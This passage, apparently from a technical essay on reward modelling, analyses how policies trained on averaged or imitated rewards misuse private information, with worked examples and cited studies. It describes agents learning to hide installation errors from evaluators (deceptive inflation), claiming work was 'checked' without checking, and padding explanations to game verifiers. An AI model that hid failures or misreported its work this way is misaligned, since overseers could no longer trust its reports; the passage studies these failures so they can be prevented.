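| No reference | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| The final answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| The full reasoning that led to the answer | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain remained when the teacher had no reference. The teacher scored the attempts with its reasoning mode on, while the student wrote them with that mode off. Their probabilities therefore differed even when both had the same information, and the student could learn from that difference. The polished solution's advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reference's content still mattered somewhat, since replacing a polished solution with one for a different problem lowered performance by about two points.

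The same references made the student worse instead of better when it wrote long reasoned attempts during training rather than short direct ones. This happened both with this model and with one from another family. Zhang and colleagues simultaneously changed the length of the attempts and the share of each attempt that the teacher scored, so the cause isn't clear.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged data across three student models and three benchmarks of multi-step tasks. How much the data helped the teacher solve a task was a poor predictor of how much the student would learn. The kinds that helped the student learn changed the teacher's recommendations most strongly at the steps where the student had gone wrong.

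## Knowledge that the averaged reward does not pay for

Suppose the date service keeps a profile of each user that always shows which date order the user means. The policy has access to the profile, so it could answer every request correctly. The imitator doesn't have access, so it still predicts 0.70 for the reply with both readings and at most 0.55 for a single date. A policy trained on those predictions learns to give both readings to everyone. The grader accepts 70% of its replies, but would have accepted all of them if the policy had used the profile.

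The profile is the policy's *private information*, $u$. Write

$$h(x, y, u) = \mathbb{E}[g(x, y, z) \mid x, y, u]$$

for the average verdict given everything the policy knows. An ideal imitator trained on outputs from blind policies predicts the average of $h$ over the possible values of $u$:

$$f(x, y) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, h(x, y, u).$$

This prediction is correct as an average, but it covers a wider group of cases than the one the policy faces. Because $u$ doesn't appear in $f$, the output with the highest reward is the same whatever the policy knows.

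### Where private information comes from

Tools are an obvious source of such knowledge. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that people who rate ChatGPT's answers don't see the web pages it read, and that software agents do much of their work in the background. In their model, the policy sees the full state of its environment, while a human evaluator sees only part and forms a belief about the rest. If a given state always produces the same observation for the evaluator, the reward learned from unlimited comparisons equals the true return averaged over the evaluator's belief. The evaluator averages before each comparison, so the result is a mean and not a Borda count. Unlike an ideal imitator's average, this mean can be wrong, because the evaluator's belief can be wrong.

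A user's history can also give a policy information that the imitator lacks. A chatbot may have a record of a user's ulcer, which makes advice to fast dangerous for that user, while an imitator that receives only the latest message averages over everyone who might have sent it. Files can also provide such information, depending on what the developer shows the imitator. The reward model of Shum and colleagues receives the full record of each attempt, so a file that the agent opened during the attempt is not hidden from it.

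The policy may also have some sense of how hard a task is for it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict success from models' internal activations before the models had written anything. For a small maths model, the probe had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.61 for a predictor that used only question length. Using such probes to choose a model for each problem matched the best single model on one benchmark at 70% lower cost. The signal was weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, where the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 with longer reasoning. A policy can also learn more once it has started. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found signs of eventual success within the first few tokens of reasoning.

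It is less clear that this sense of difficulty is private to each model. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two language models learned to predict from the questions alone which ones each model would answer correctly, and each predicted the other's results about as well as its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behavior and asked them to predict their next behavior. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while those of another model reading the same records reached 0.28. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that the probabilities a model gave its answers did contain information particular to that model, but other models' average accuracy was a much better guide to which kinds of question the model should hand off.

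An imitator may therefore be able to estimate difficulty itself, provided its input identifies the policy it is judging. *$V_0$* (2026) points out that a reward model without that information can't distinguish a question that is hard for a weak model from one that is hard for a strong model. The user's profile is a safer example of private information, because even a more capable imitator would have no access to it.

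### Attempting tasks that will probably fail

In the date example, the averaged reward understates how good the right date is. The averaged reward can also overstate how good an output is, in which case the policy acts when it has reason not to. Suppose a coding agent can either attempt a repair or abstain. Half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, but the difference shows only in project files that the agent can read and the imitator can't.

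| Action | Averaged reward | True average, easy tasks | True average, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy learns to attempt every task, because attempting gets an average verdict of 0.6 and abstaining gets 0.5. It would average 0.75 if it abstained on the hard tasks, and it has the information it needs to do so.

Raising the credit for abstaining doesn't solve the problem. If the grader gave 0.65 for abstaining, the policy would abstain on every task, including the easy ones it would certainly have solved. It would average 0.65, although it could have averaged 0.825.

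Training on the grader's own verdicts would reward the agent for using the files. Attempts on hard tasks would score 0.2 on average, less than the credit for abstaining, while attempts on easy tasks would score 1.0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* used true verdicts in this way, and moderate credit for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

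Models sometimes leave such knowledge unused. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open-weight reasoning models maths problems that lacked necessary information or had other fatal flaws. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, probes on the models' activations mostly distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers monitored this signal and intervened, the models abstained on 61% to 78% of the unsolvable problems, and their accuracy on the solvable ones fell by at most 2.5 points.

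Training may contribute to the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested one family of models after each stage of training and found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made them abstain less often when they should. Reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while they worked but then gave a definite answer. But neither study involved an averaged reward, and accurate graders that give no credit for abstaining also encourage guessing. These results show that models can fail to use what they know, but not that averaging is the cause.

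### Ties, costs and habits

A policy that maximizes only $f$ gains no reward from using $u$, but in practice other factors also affect its outputs. If two outputs have the same reward, the policy can choose between them by any rule, including one that uses $u$.

Such ties can arise when developers retrain the imitator on replies from a policy that always gives the date the user meant. The imitator then predicts 1 for either single date, which is the correct average for that policy. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how a policy behaves would judge its average return correctly, even without observing anything. But the retrained imitator would also predict 1 if the policy gave the wrong date, so the policy loses nothing whether it keeps reading the profile or stops.

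Deductions from the reward can provide an incentive if they depend on $u$. Suppose attempts at hard tasks take longer, and the developer deducts 0.15 for the extra time. An attempt at a hard task then earns 0.45, so the agent abstains on hard tasks and attempts easy ones, as it should. This is partly luck, because a deduction of 0.05 would have changed nothing. A deduction that is the same for every user doesn't help. If the developer deducted 0.20 for the longer date reply, the reward for that reply would fall to 0.50, and the policy would write "March 4, 2026" for every user.

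Habits can preserve some use of private information because developers usually penalize a policy for drifting from its starting point. With the standard penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x, u) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x, u)\, e^{f(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives the date in the user's own order 90% of the time and both readings otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Training to the optimum raises the averaged reward from 0.52 to 0.67 but lowers the true acceptance rate from 0.97 to 0.76. The penalty keeps the policy slightly above the 0.70 it would get by always hedging, but the developer, who sees only the averaged reward, would think that training had gone well.

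### How large the loss can be

A short argument bounds the policy's regret, which here means its shortfall against the best policy that also knows $u$. Fix the task and $u$. Let $\hat y$ be the output with the highest averaged reward, let $y^*$ be the output with the highest $h$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between $f$ and $h$ for any output. Leaving out $x$ and $u$ to keep the formula short,

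$$h(y^*) - h(\hat y) = [h(y^*) - f(y^*)] + [f(y^*) - f(\hat y)] + [f(\hat y) - h(\hat y)].$$

The first and last brackets are at most $\varepsilon$, and the middle one is never positive because $\hat y$ has the highest averaged reward. The regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. We used the same reasoning to bound the harm from an imperfect imitator, but here the gap remains even if the imitator is perfect.

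The bound can be reached. Suppose two outputs both have an averaged reward of 0.5 but, given $u$, one certainly passes and the other certainly fails. The largest gap is 0.5, and a policy that picks the failing output has a regret of 1.

The bound is often loose. If a user meant the day first, the averaged reward for "March 4, 2026" is 0.55 too high. The bound is then 1.10, which is uninformative because verdicts lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The actual regret is 0.30. For the coding agent's hard tasks, the largest gap is 0.4 and the bound is 0.8, but the regret is again 0.30.

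Only the gaps for $y^*$ and $\hat y$ matter, but the developer doesn't know in advance which outputs those will be. A small average gap on existing outputs doesn't guarantee small gaps for these two, because optimization changes the distribution of outputs, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

For a policy that ignores $u$ completely, there is an exact formula. It gives the same output $\hat y$ for every value of $u$, so the amounts by which $f$ overstates and understates that output cancel out. Its regret, averaged over $u$, is

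$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_y h(x, y, u)\big] - \max_y f(x, y).$$

This is the value of knowing $u$, so the policy loses all of it, which is 0.30 for the dates and 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 for the coding tasks. If $\varepsilon$ now covers every value of $u$, this average is also at most $\varepsilon$, because no output's $h$ can exceed the highest $f$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

### Hospital report cards

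Hospitals have also been judged on data that left out some of what they knew. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But analysts can adjust only for what is in their data, and doctors usually know more than that about their patients. A hospital could therefore improve its figures by choosing patients who were healthier than the data suggested.

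*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It measured illness by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. By this measure, the report cards lowered the average illness of patients chosen for bypass surgery by 3.7% to 5.3%. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such decline.

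The report cards also increased the number of bypass operations after heart attacks, but only among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards helped match sicker patients with suitable hospitals but reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

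The study doesn't establish how much of this selection relied on private information. Dranove and colleagues suggest two other motives. Weaker hospitals might treat easy cases to make themselves hard to distinguish from better ones, and cautious surgeons might avoid very sick patients because their results are less predictable. Either motive could produce selection even if the analysts knew everything the doctors knew.

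### A baseline that is right on average

Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, ask what a regulator should reward instead. Rewarding the average outcome of treated patients can cause unlimited regret, because it ignores what would have happened to them without treatment. Their alternative gives the hospital a reward of

$$Y - \mu_0(X)$$

for each patient it treats. Here $Y$ is the patient's actual outcome, $X$ is what the regulator knows about the patient, and $\mu_0(X)$ is the average outcome of such patients without treatment. If the hospital also knows only $X$, it maximizes its total reward by treating exactly those patients who benefit on average, and its regret is zero.

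Suppose the hospital also knows $U$, which the regulator doesn't. The true baseline for a patient is then $\mu_0(X, U)$, but the regulator still subtracts $\mu_0(X)$. Theorem 3 in the paper states that the regret is at most $2\gamma$, where

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}\,|\mu_0(X) - \mu_0(X, U)|$$

is the average error in the baseline.

Proposition 5 shows that the regret can come arbitrarily close to $\gamma$. In a numerical version of its example, half of the patients would score 10 untreated and 1 treated, while the other half would score −10 untreated and 0 treated. The average untreated score is 0, so the hospital gets a reward of 1 for treating each patient in the first group, even though treatment harms them, and no reward for treating patients in the second group, whom it would help. If the hospital treats only the first group, its regret is 9.5, which is close to the $\gamma$ of 10.

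The factor of two in Theorem 3 turns out to be unnecessary. Let $\pi^*$ be the best treatment rule and $\hat\pi$ the one that earns the hospital most, each giving the probability of treating a patient. Since $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much as $\pi^*$, the regret is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi^* - \hat\pi)(\mu_0(X) - \mu_0(X, U))\big] \le \gamma,$$

because the two probabilities never differ by more than 1. So $\gamma$ is the exact worst case. The general bound for reward models needs the factor of two because the reward can be wrong about both the chosen output and the best one. Here the reward for treating a patient contains one error, and the reward for leaving the patient untreated contains none.

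### Horses and strokes

Wang and colleagues tested their rewards on two medical data sets. One describes 300 horses with colic, some of which had surgery. The other comes from a trial in which 7,264 stroke patients received aspirin, alone or with a high dose of heparin, a blood thinner. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each data set and treated its predictions as the true outcomes, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show what real hospitals would do. The table gives the regret when the hospital knows every recorded feature of its patients.

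| Reward for the hospital | Regret, horse colic | Regret, stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of treated patients | 0.1477 | 0.0251 |
| Gain over baseline, regulator knows every feature | 0 | 0 |
| Gain over baseline, regulator knows no features | 0.0476 | 0.0741 |
| Gain over baseline, regulator knows demographics | 0.0476 | 0.0891 |

Giving the regulator demographic information raised the regret from 0.0741 to 0.0891 for the stroke patients, while knowing the horses' age changed nothing. More information can hurt because a baseline that is more accurate on average can still be worse for particular patients. Suppose the average untreated score is 5 for all patients but 2 for older ones, and one older patient would score 4 without treatment and 3 with it. The hospital would lose 2 by treating this patient under the general baseline, but would gain 1 under the baseline for older patients,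 even though the treatment does harm.

The stroke results also show that a well-designed reward with a coarse baseline can do worse than a crude reward. Rewarding the average outcome led the hospital to treat almost nobody, which did little harm because heparin helped only 19% of the patients. Under the well-designed reward with a featureless baseline, the hospital treated 48% of them, and the patients did worse overall than if it had treated none. Wang and colleagues reduced regret substantially by giving the regulator the most informative features, and needed fewer than half of the features to do so.

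### How far the comparison goes

The regulator's baseline and the imitator's prediction are both correct averages over information that someone else has. Being right on average isn't enough to produce the best decisions, and the gap between the coarse average and the finer one limits the loss.

The main difference is that the hospital receives credit for its treated patients' actual outcomes. Those outcomes depend on $U$, so the hospital has a strong motive to use its private information, which it does against the regulator's aims. A policy trained only on $f$ earns no extra reward for using such information. It wastes what it knows, but it does no worse than a policy trained on the same reward without that information, unless it chooses badly between actions with equal reward.

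For the same reason, the harm from giving the regulator more information doesn't occur here. Suppose an ideal imitator is given some of the information the policy has, such as the user's country. Its averages are still correct, and a policy that maximizes them can choose the best output for each country separately, so the policy's expected verdict can't fall. A real imitator might misuse the extra information, but that would be an error in the imitator, not an effect of averaging.

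The comparison is much closer when a developer mixes true verdicts with averages. Suppose hidden tests score a coding agent's own repairs, but handing a task to an engineer earns a fixed reward of 0.5, because engineers solve half of all tasks. Half the tasks are routine and half are obscure, and the agent can tell which is which from the project files.

| Kind of task | Agent's success rate | Engineers' success rate | Reward for handing over |
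|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Obscure | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent learns to attempt the routine tasks, which engineers would do better, and to hand over the obscure ones, which they would do worse. This division solves 45% of the tasks, while the best division would solve 60%. If the agent ignored the files and attempted everything, it would solve 55%, so its knowledge makes the results worse in this case.

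Another approach to private information, used in economics, is to ask for it. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which an agent reports what it knows and the principal tailors its response to the report. The principal designs the responses so that honesty is the agent's best strategy. This can work when agents with different information prefer different responses. But a policy that maximizes $f$ has the same preferences whatever $u$ is. If the imitator rewards replies that claim "your profile shows that you put the month first", the policy learns to make that claim to every user, including those whose profiles show the opposite.

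## Signals of quality that a policy can produce at will

If the people who wrote "your profile shows that you put the month first" in the training data had read the profile, their words were reliable evidence about the hidden note, and the grader accepted their replies. An imitator that rewards the phrase then correctly predicts the grader's verdicts on that data. But a policy can write the same words without having seen a profile, in which case they are not evidence about the note.

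The average here was right for the people who wrote the training data but is wrong for the policy. This is a different problem from that of a correct but coarse average, which can leave some of what a policy knows unused.

### "Checked"

Suppose engineers submit software repairs, and 60% are sound, meaning that they pass hidden tests. Before submitting, the engineers run some tests of their own, and they end their message with "checked" for 90% of the sound repairs and 10% of the unsound ones. The imitator can't judge the code, so this word is its only clue. The table shows 100 repairs.

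| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Checked" | 54 | 4 | 0.93 |
| No statement | 6 | 36 | 0.14 |
| All repairs | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

An ideal imitator predicts 0.93 for a repair with the statement and 0.14 for one without it. For the engineers' own work, these predictions are calibrated and correctly average 0.60.

Suppose a policy makes repairs exactly as good as the engineers' and then trains on these predictions. It learns to write "checked" every time. Its averaged reward rises to 0.93, but still only 60% of its repairs are sound.

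The statement needn't be common to have this effect. If engineers wrote "checked" on only 9% of the sound repairs and 1% of the unsound ones, the imitator would still predict 0.93, because sound repairs would still be nine times as likely as unsound ones to carry the word. Collecting more of the engineers' repairs wouldn't change the prediction, since unlimited data would also give 0.93.

The statement does more damage than inflating the score when it replaces work that the policy should be doing. Suppose that running its own tests would raise the policy's share of sound repairs from 0.60 to 0.80, and that the developer deducts 0.10 for the extra time. Under the hidden tests, checking would still raise the policy's average score from 0.60 to 0.70. But the imitator gives 0.93 whenever the policy says it has checked, whether or not it has, so a policy that checks and says so scores 0.83, while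 one that only says so scores 0.93.

### Seeing and doing

A low barometer reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) separate questions about seeing, such as how an observation should change one's beliefs, from questions about doing, such as what would happen after an action. Causal notation marks the difference with the operator $\mathrm{do}(y)$, which means that someone sets $y$ from outside, overriding its usual causes, and leaves everything else alone.

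To apply this to the repairs, treat the code as given, so that $y$ is only the closing statement and $z$ is whether the code is sound. The average among cases where an author was observed to write $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid x, y] = \sum_z P(z \mid x, y)\, g(x, y, z).$$

The average if someone simply produced $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid x, \mathrm{do}(y)] = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, g(x, y, z),$$

because adding a word to the message doesn't change whether the code is sound. For "checked", the observed average is 0.93 and the produced average is 0.60. A developer could measure the produced average by adding or deleting the word at random before showing each repair to the imitator.

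Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(z \mid x, y) = P(z \mid x)\, \frac{P(y \mid x, z)}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

The fraction compares how often authors wrote $y$ when the hidden data was $z$ with how often they wrote it overall. If the authors knew nothing about $z$, it always equals 1 and the two averages agree, which is why a blind policy should learn from blind authors' outputs. Otherwise, subtracting one average from the other gives

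$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid x, y] - \mathbb{E}[g \mid x, \mathrm{do}(y)] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_z\big(P(y \mid x, z),\, g(x, y, z)\big)}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where the covariance is over the hidden data for the task. An output is overrated to the extent that its authors chose it when they knew it would pass. For "checked" the covariance is 0.192 and the word appears 58% of the time, so the difference is 0.33. With informed authors in the date example, the observed average for "March 4, 2026" is 1 and the produced average is 0.55.

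Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, illustrate it with medical records that list each patient's treatment and outcome, but not the warning signs or intuition that led the doctor to choose the treatment. In their causal diagram, this hidden context affects the doctor's action but not the action of a new policy that sees only the records. A reward learned from the doctor's choices therefore no longer describes the results of the policy's choices.

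Economists mostly work with data in which people's choices correlate with unobserved causes of the outcome, whereas reinforcement learning researchers can usually generate fresh data from the policy they are studying (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). A developer who trains an imitator on other people's outputs has the same kind of data as the economists, even if the policy itself trains on fresh samples.

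Reward models can also pick up signals that nobody intended as evidence. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses the term "Causal Goodhart", an idea it credits to Manheim and Garrabrant, for a reward model's reliance on features that correlate with the right label but don't cause it. In its experiments with simulated robots, standard reward models soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew, because the additional data contained the same misleading features. Prompts can mislead a reward model in a similar way. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers users who write their own prompts and then judge the replies, so what they ask for is correlated with what they value. A reward model that relies on this correlation may fail when the developer chooses the prompts.

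A policy can exploit a signal only if it can produce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one, and calls a false acceptance exploitable if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A single word at the end of a message easily meets this condition. An imitator may also reward elegant proofs because they are usually right, but a policy that can't write elegant proofs can't exploit this.

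### Evaluators who see only the log

In the "checked" example, the code was already sound or unsound when the policy added its statement. When an agent acts on a computer, the hidden data also includes what the agent did. Lang and colleagues study this case with a human evaluator who sees a log but not everything that happened.

Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value, and $o(s)$ what the evaluator sees. The evaluator assigns the probability $B(s' \mid o)$ to each course of events $s'$ that might lie behind the observation. A policy trained on unlimited comparisons from this evaluator maximizes

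$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')\Big]$$

instead of the true objective $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G(s)]$.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that depends on them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and a failed attempt at CUDA brings the total to −4. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. A failure is then worth −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. If the evaluator suspects with probability $p_H$ that such a log conceals a failure, the log looks worth

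$$(1 - p_H) \times 1 + p_H \times (-5) = 1 - 6p_H.$$

Their formulas give the following average values for a trusting evaluator ($p_H = 0.5$, with a 50% chance that the installation succeeds) and a suspicious one ($p_H = 0.9$, with a 10% chance).

| What the agent does | Trusting: true value | Trusting: apparent value | Suspicious: true value | Suspicious: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
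| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting evaluator, the agent learns to hide errors, although logging them would be better. With the suspicious evaluator, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But stopping looks like a cover-up to this evaluator, so the agent attempts the installation where the evaluator can see it, and usually fails.

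Lang and colleagues call these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates what happened under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher, and overjustification if its $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower. Neither definition requires intent. Overjustification can look like a virtue because it makes the evaluator better informed. In their example, a PhD student could report last week's work to an advisor in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

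Theorem 4.5 states that at least one of the two must occur under three conditions. Each course of events always produces the same observation, the learned policy maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and the truly best policy it is compared with doesn't maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$. The proof is short. For any policy, the overestimates minus the underestimates equal the total misjudgement:

$$E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

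Write this for the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and for the best policy $\pi^*$, then subtract and rearrange:

$$[E^+(\hat\pi) - E^+(\pi^*)] + [E^-(\pi^*) - E^-(\hat\pi)] = [J_{\text{obs}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)] + [J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)].$$

Both brackets on the right are positive because each policy is strictly better by its own standard, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. If the bracket with $E^+$ is positive, the learned policy shows deceptive inflation, and if the bracket with $E^-$ is positive, it shows overjustification.

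More careful feedback can't always prevent this. In another of their examples, two results look identical to the evaluator, and the better one is slightly harder to reach. The learned reward is the same for both results whatever preferences the evaluator reports, so the policy isn't trained to reach the better one.

Lang and colleagues also tested the theory in simulation. They fitted a reward to a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities and then calculated the best policy for it. In all ten training runs, the learned policy did what the theory predicts in both settings from the table. In a second example, the task was to install NumPy, a Python package whose installation leaves no message when it succeeds. If the evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant success, the agent skipped the installation and got credit for it. If the evaluator was only 10% sure, the agent installed NumPy and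 produced a long log that the user didn't want.

The learning algorithm was then given the evaluator's exact beliefs in each situation. It learned the best policy in three of the four settings, one of them by luck according to the paper. In the setting with the trusting evaluator, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the error-hiding setting, so the feedback can't be used to work out the value of each outcome separately. The experiments confirm the mechanism, but they use tiny environments with only a few possible actions, so they don't measure how often real models behave this way.

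$J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for the ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how the policy behaves. The belief $B(s' \mid o)$ is then the true probability of $s'$ given the log, so averaging the reasoner's estimates over the possible logs gives the policy's true value. An evaluator who knew that the agent always attempts CUDA and hides errors would treat a silent log as a certain failure, worth −5. The evaluator would then value hiding errors at 3.0, its true value, and would rate logging them higher, at 3.5. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that people know the policy this well, but a developer can approximate this knowledge in an imitator by retraining it on the current policy's outputs.

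### Citing every feature

It is usually hard to tell how far a rising reward has drifted from true quality, because nobody can compute the true quality of each output. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute it. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can list every minimal reason for a decision, meaning every set of features that settles the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

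The true score is an $F_1$ score with small deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with either this exact verifier or one of several degraded versions, while the exact verifier scored every output in the background.

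One degraded version measures only recall. Another rewards any set of features that is sufficient to settle the decision, no matter how many unnecessary features it includes. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731, and the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations.

| Training verifier | Preferred the worse explanation | Its own score after training | True score after training |
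|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | Same as true score | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Recall only | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |

Training on recall alone produced a nearly perfect reported score but left the model slightly worse than before training. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score by 0.14 on average, so the task was learnable. The average number of features the recall-only model cited rose from 6.1 to 7.4 during training, while the models trained with the exact verifier ended below 4. An explanation that cites eight features, including the only three that matter, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so its $F_1$ score is 0.55. The long medical answers came from the same kind of reward.

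The recall-only verifier is a hand-written formula, not a learned imitator, and its errors don't come from informed authors. But the policy can produce a long list of features at will, just as it can write "checked", and the verifier's score doesn't show that the list has stopped indicating quality. Before policy training, the verifier ranked 87% of the test pairs correctly, which many developers would consider good enough.

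Random errors did as much harm but were easier to notice. One verifier got each feature's status wrong 15% of the time. It preferred the worse explanation in 14.3% of pairs, about as often as the recall-only verifier. Models trained with it ended with true scores of 0.678 and 0.648. But the verifier gave them even lower scores, about 0.52 and 0.35 near the end of training, so a developer would have known that something was wrong.

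Scores that were too high or too low did little harm if the verifier still ranked explanations mostly correctly. A language model used as the judge gave the untrained model a score of 0.884, when its true score was 0.731. But the judge ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time, and the model trained with it reached a true score of 0.865.

The size of the damage varies a lot. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten further runs with different software, models and settings. In every run, the final true score was lower than that of the exact verifier's model, but the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. In one pair of runs, a model that started with a true score of 0.672 lost almost nothing, whereas a better-trained version that started at 0.764 lost 0.087. A more capable model may therefore be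 better at exploiting the verifier, although five planned attempts to explain the variation all failed.

### Refitting on current outputs

The obvious response to a misleading signal is to collect verdicts on the current policy's outputs and retrain the imitator on them. When the policy ends every message with "checked", 60% of the repairs in the new data are sound, so the retrained imitator's prediction falls from 0.93 to 0.60 and is calibrated again.

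But a prediction of 0.60 for every repair can't separate sound repairs from unsound ones. The word was useful evidence while only the engineers used it, but the policy's overuse has made it uninformative, and retraining can't recover information that the outputs no longer contain. Retraining doesn't make the policy check its work either. The imitator still can't detect whether the policy checked, so a policy that checks earns 0.50 after the deduction for time, while one that doesn't check earns 0.60.

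The imitator can still reward the word after it is retrained. Suppose the policy starts with the engineers' habits, because it can tell which repairs are sound as well as they can, and a penalty of strength 0.1 keeps it close to those habits. After training on the original imitator, the policy leaves out "checked" in only about 1.4 of every 1,000 messages, nearly all of them about unsound repairs. The retrained imitator correctly predicts 0.60 with the word and 0.02 without it. Omitting the word therefore lowers the policy's reward almost as much as before, even though including it gives almost no information about the repair.

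Keeping the old data also has a drawback. If half of the retraining data comes from the engineers and half from a policy that always writes "checked", the imitator predicts 0.72 when the word is present and 0.14 when it is absent. The 0.72 is right for the mixture of authors but still too high for the policy, which continues to get a higher predicted score by writing the word.

With other mixtures of retraining data, the policy can alternate between writing the extra line and leaving it out. Suppose 98% of the data comes from the latest policy and 2% from the engineers, 5% of messages lose their last line for reasons unrelated to the code, and the developer deducts 0.10 for writing the extra line.

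| Latest policy | Prediction with "checked" | Prediction without it | Better choice after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "checked" | 0.60 | 0.54 | Leave it out |
| Never writes "checked" | 0.93 | 0.60 | Write it |

When the policy uses the word constantly, the word stops being a reliable sign, so the policy drops it. Then only the engineers use it, which makes it reliable again, and the next policy brings it back. This cycle occurs even though each imitator is ideal for its own training data.

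The cycle arises because training optimizes the policy against the current imitator as if that imitator were fixed. A fully retrained imitator's average prediction for a policy equals that policy's true average verdict. If training accounted for this retraining, the policy would therefore maximize its true average verdict. It would gain nothing from writing "checked", and it would check its repairs, because doing so yields an average verdict of 0.70 rather than 0.60.

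Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy with this kind of foresight would optimize. They assume that the reward model has a single best fit to any set of outputs. The effective reward for an output is then

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g_r,\, I(x, y) \rangle.$$

$I(x, y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters caused by giving that output slightly more weight in the training data, and $\bar g_r$ is the direction of change that would most increase the policy's average reward. The extra term, which standard algorithms leave out, lowers the value of outputs that the reward model currently overrates, because retraining on them will lower their scores.

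Gauthier and colleagues argue that repeated retraining can then make things worse, because the policy's low-quality outputs reinforce the errors it exploits. In their tests on small networks, this was most likely when the reward model was too limited to represent the true reward. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, adding an approximation of the missing term gave better responses than standard retraining.

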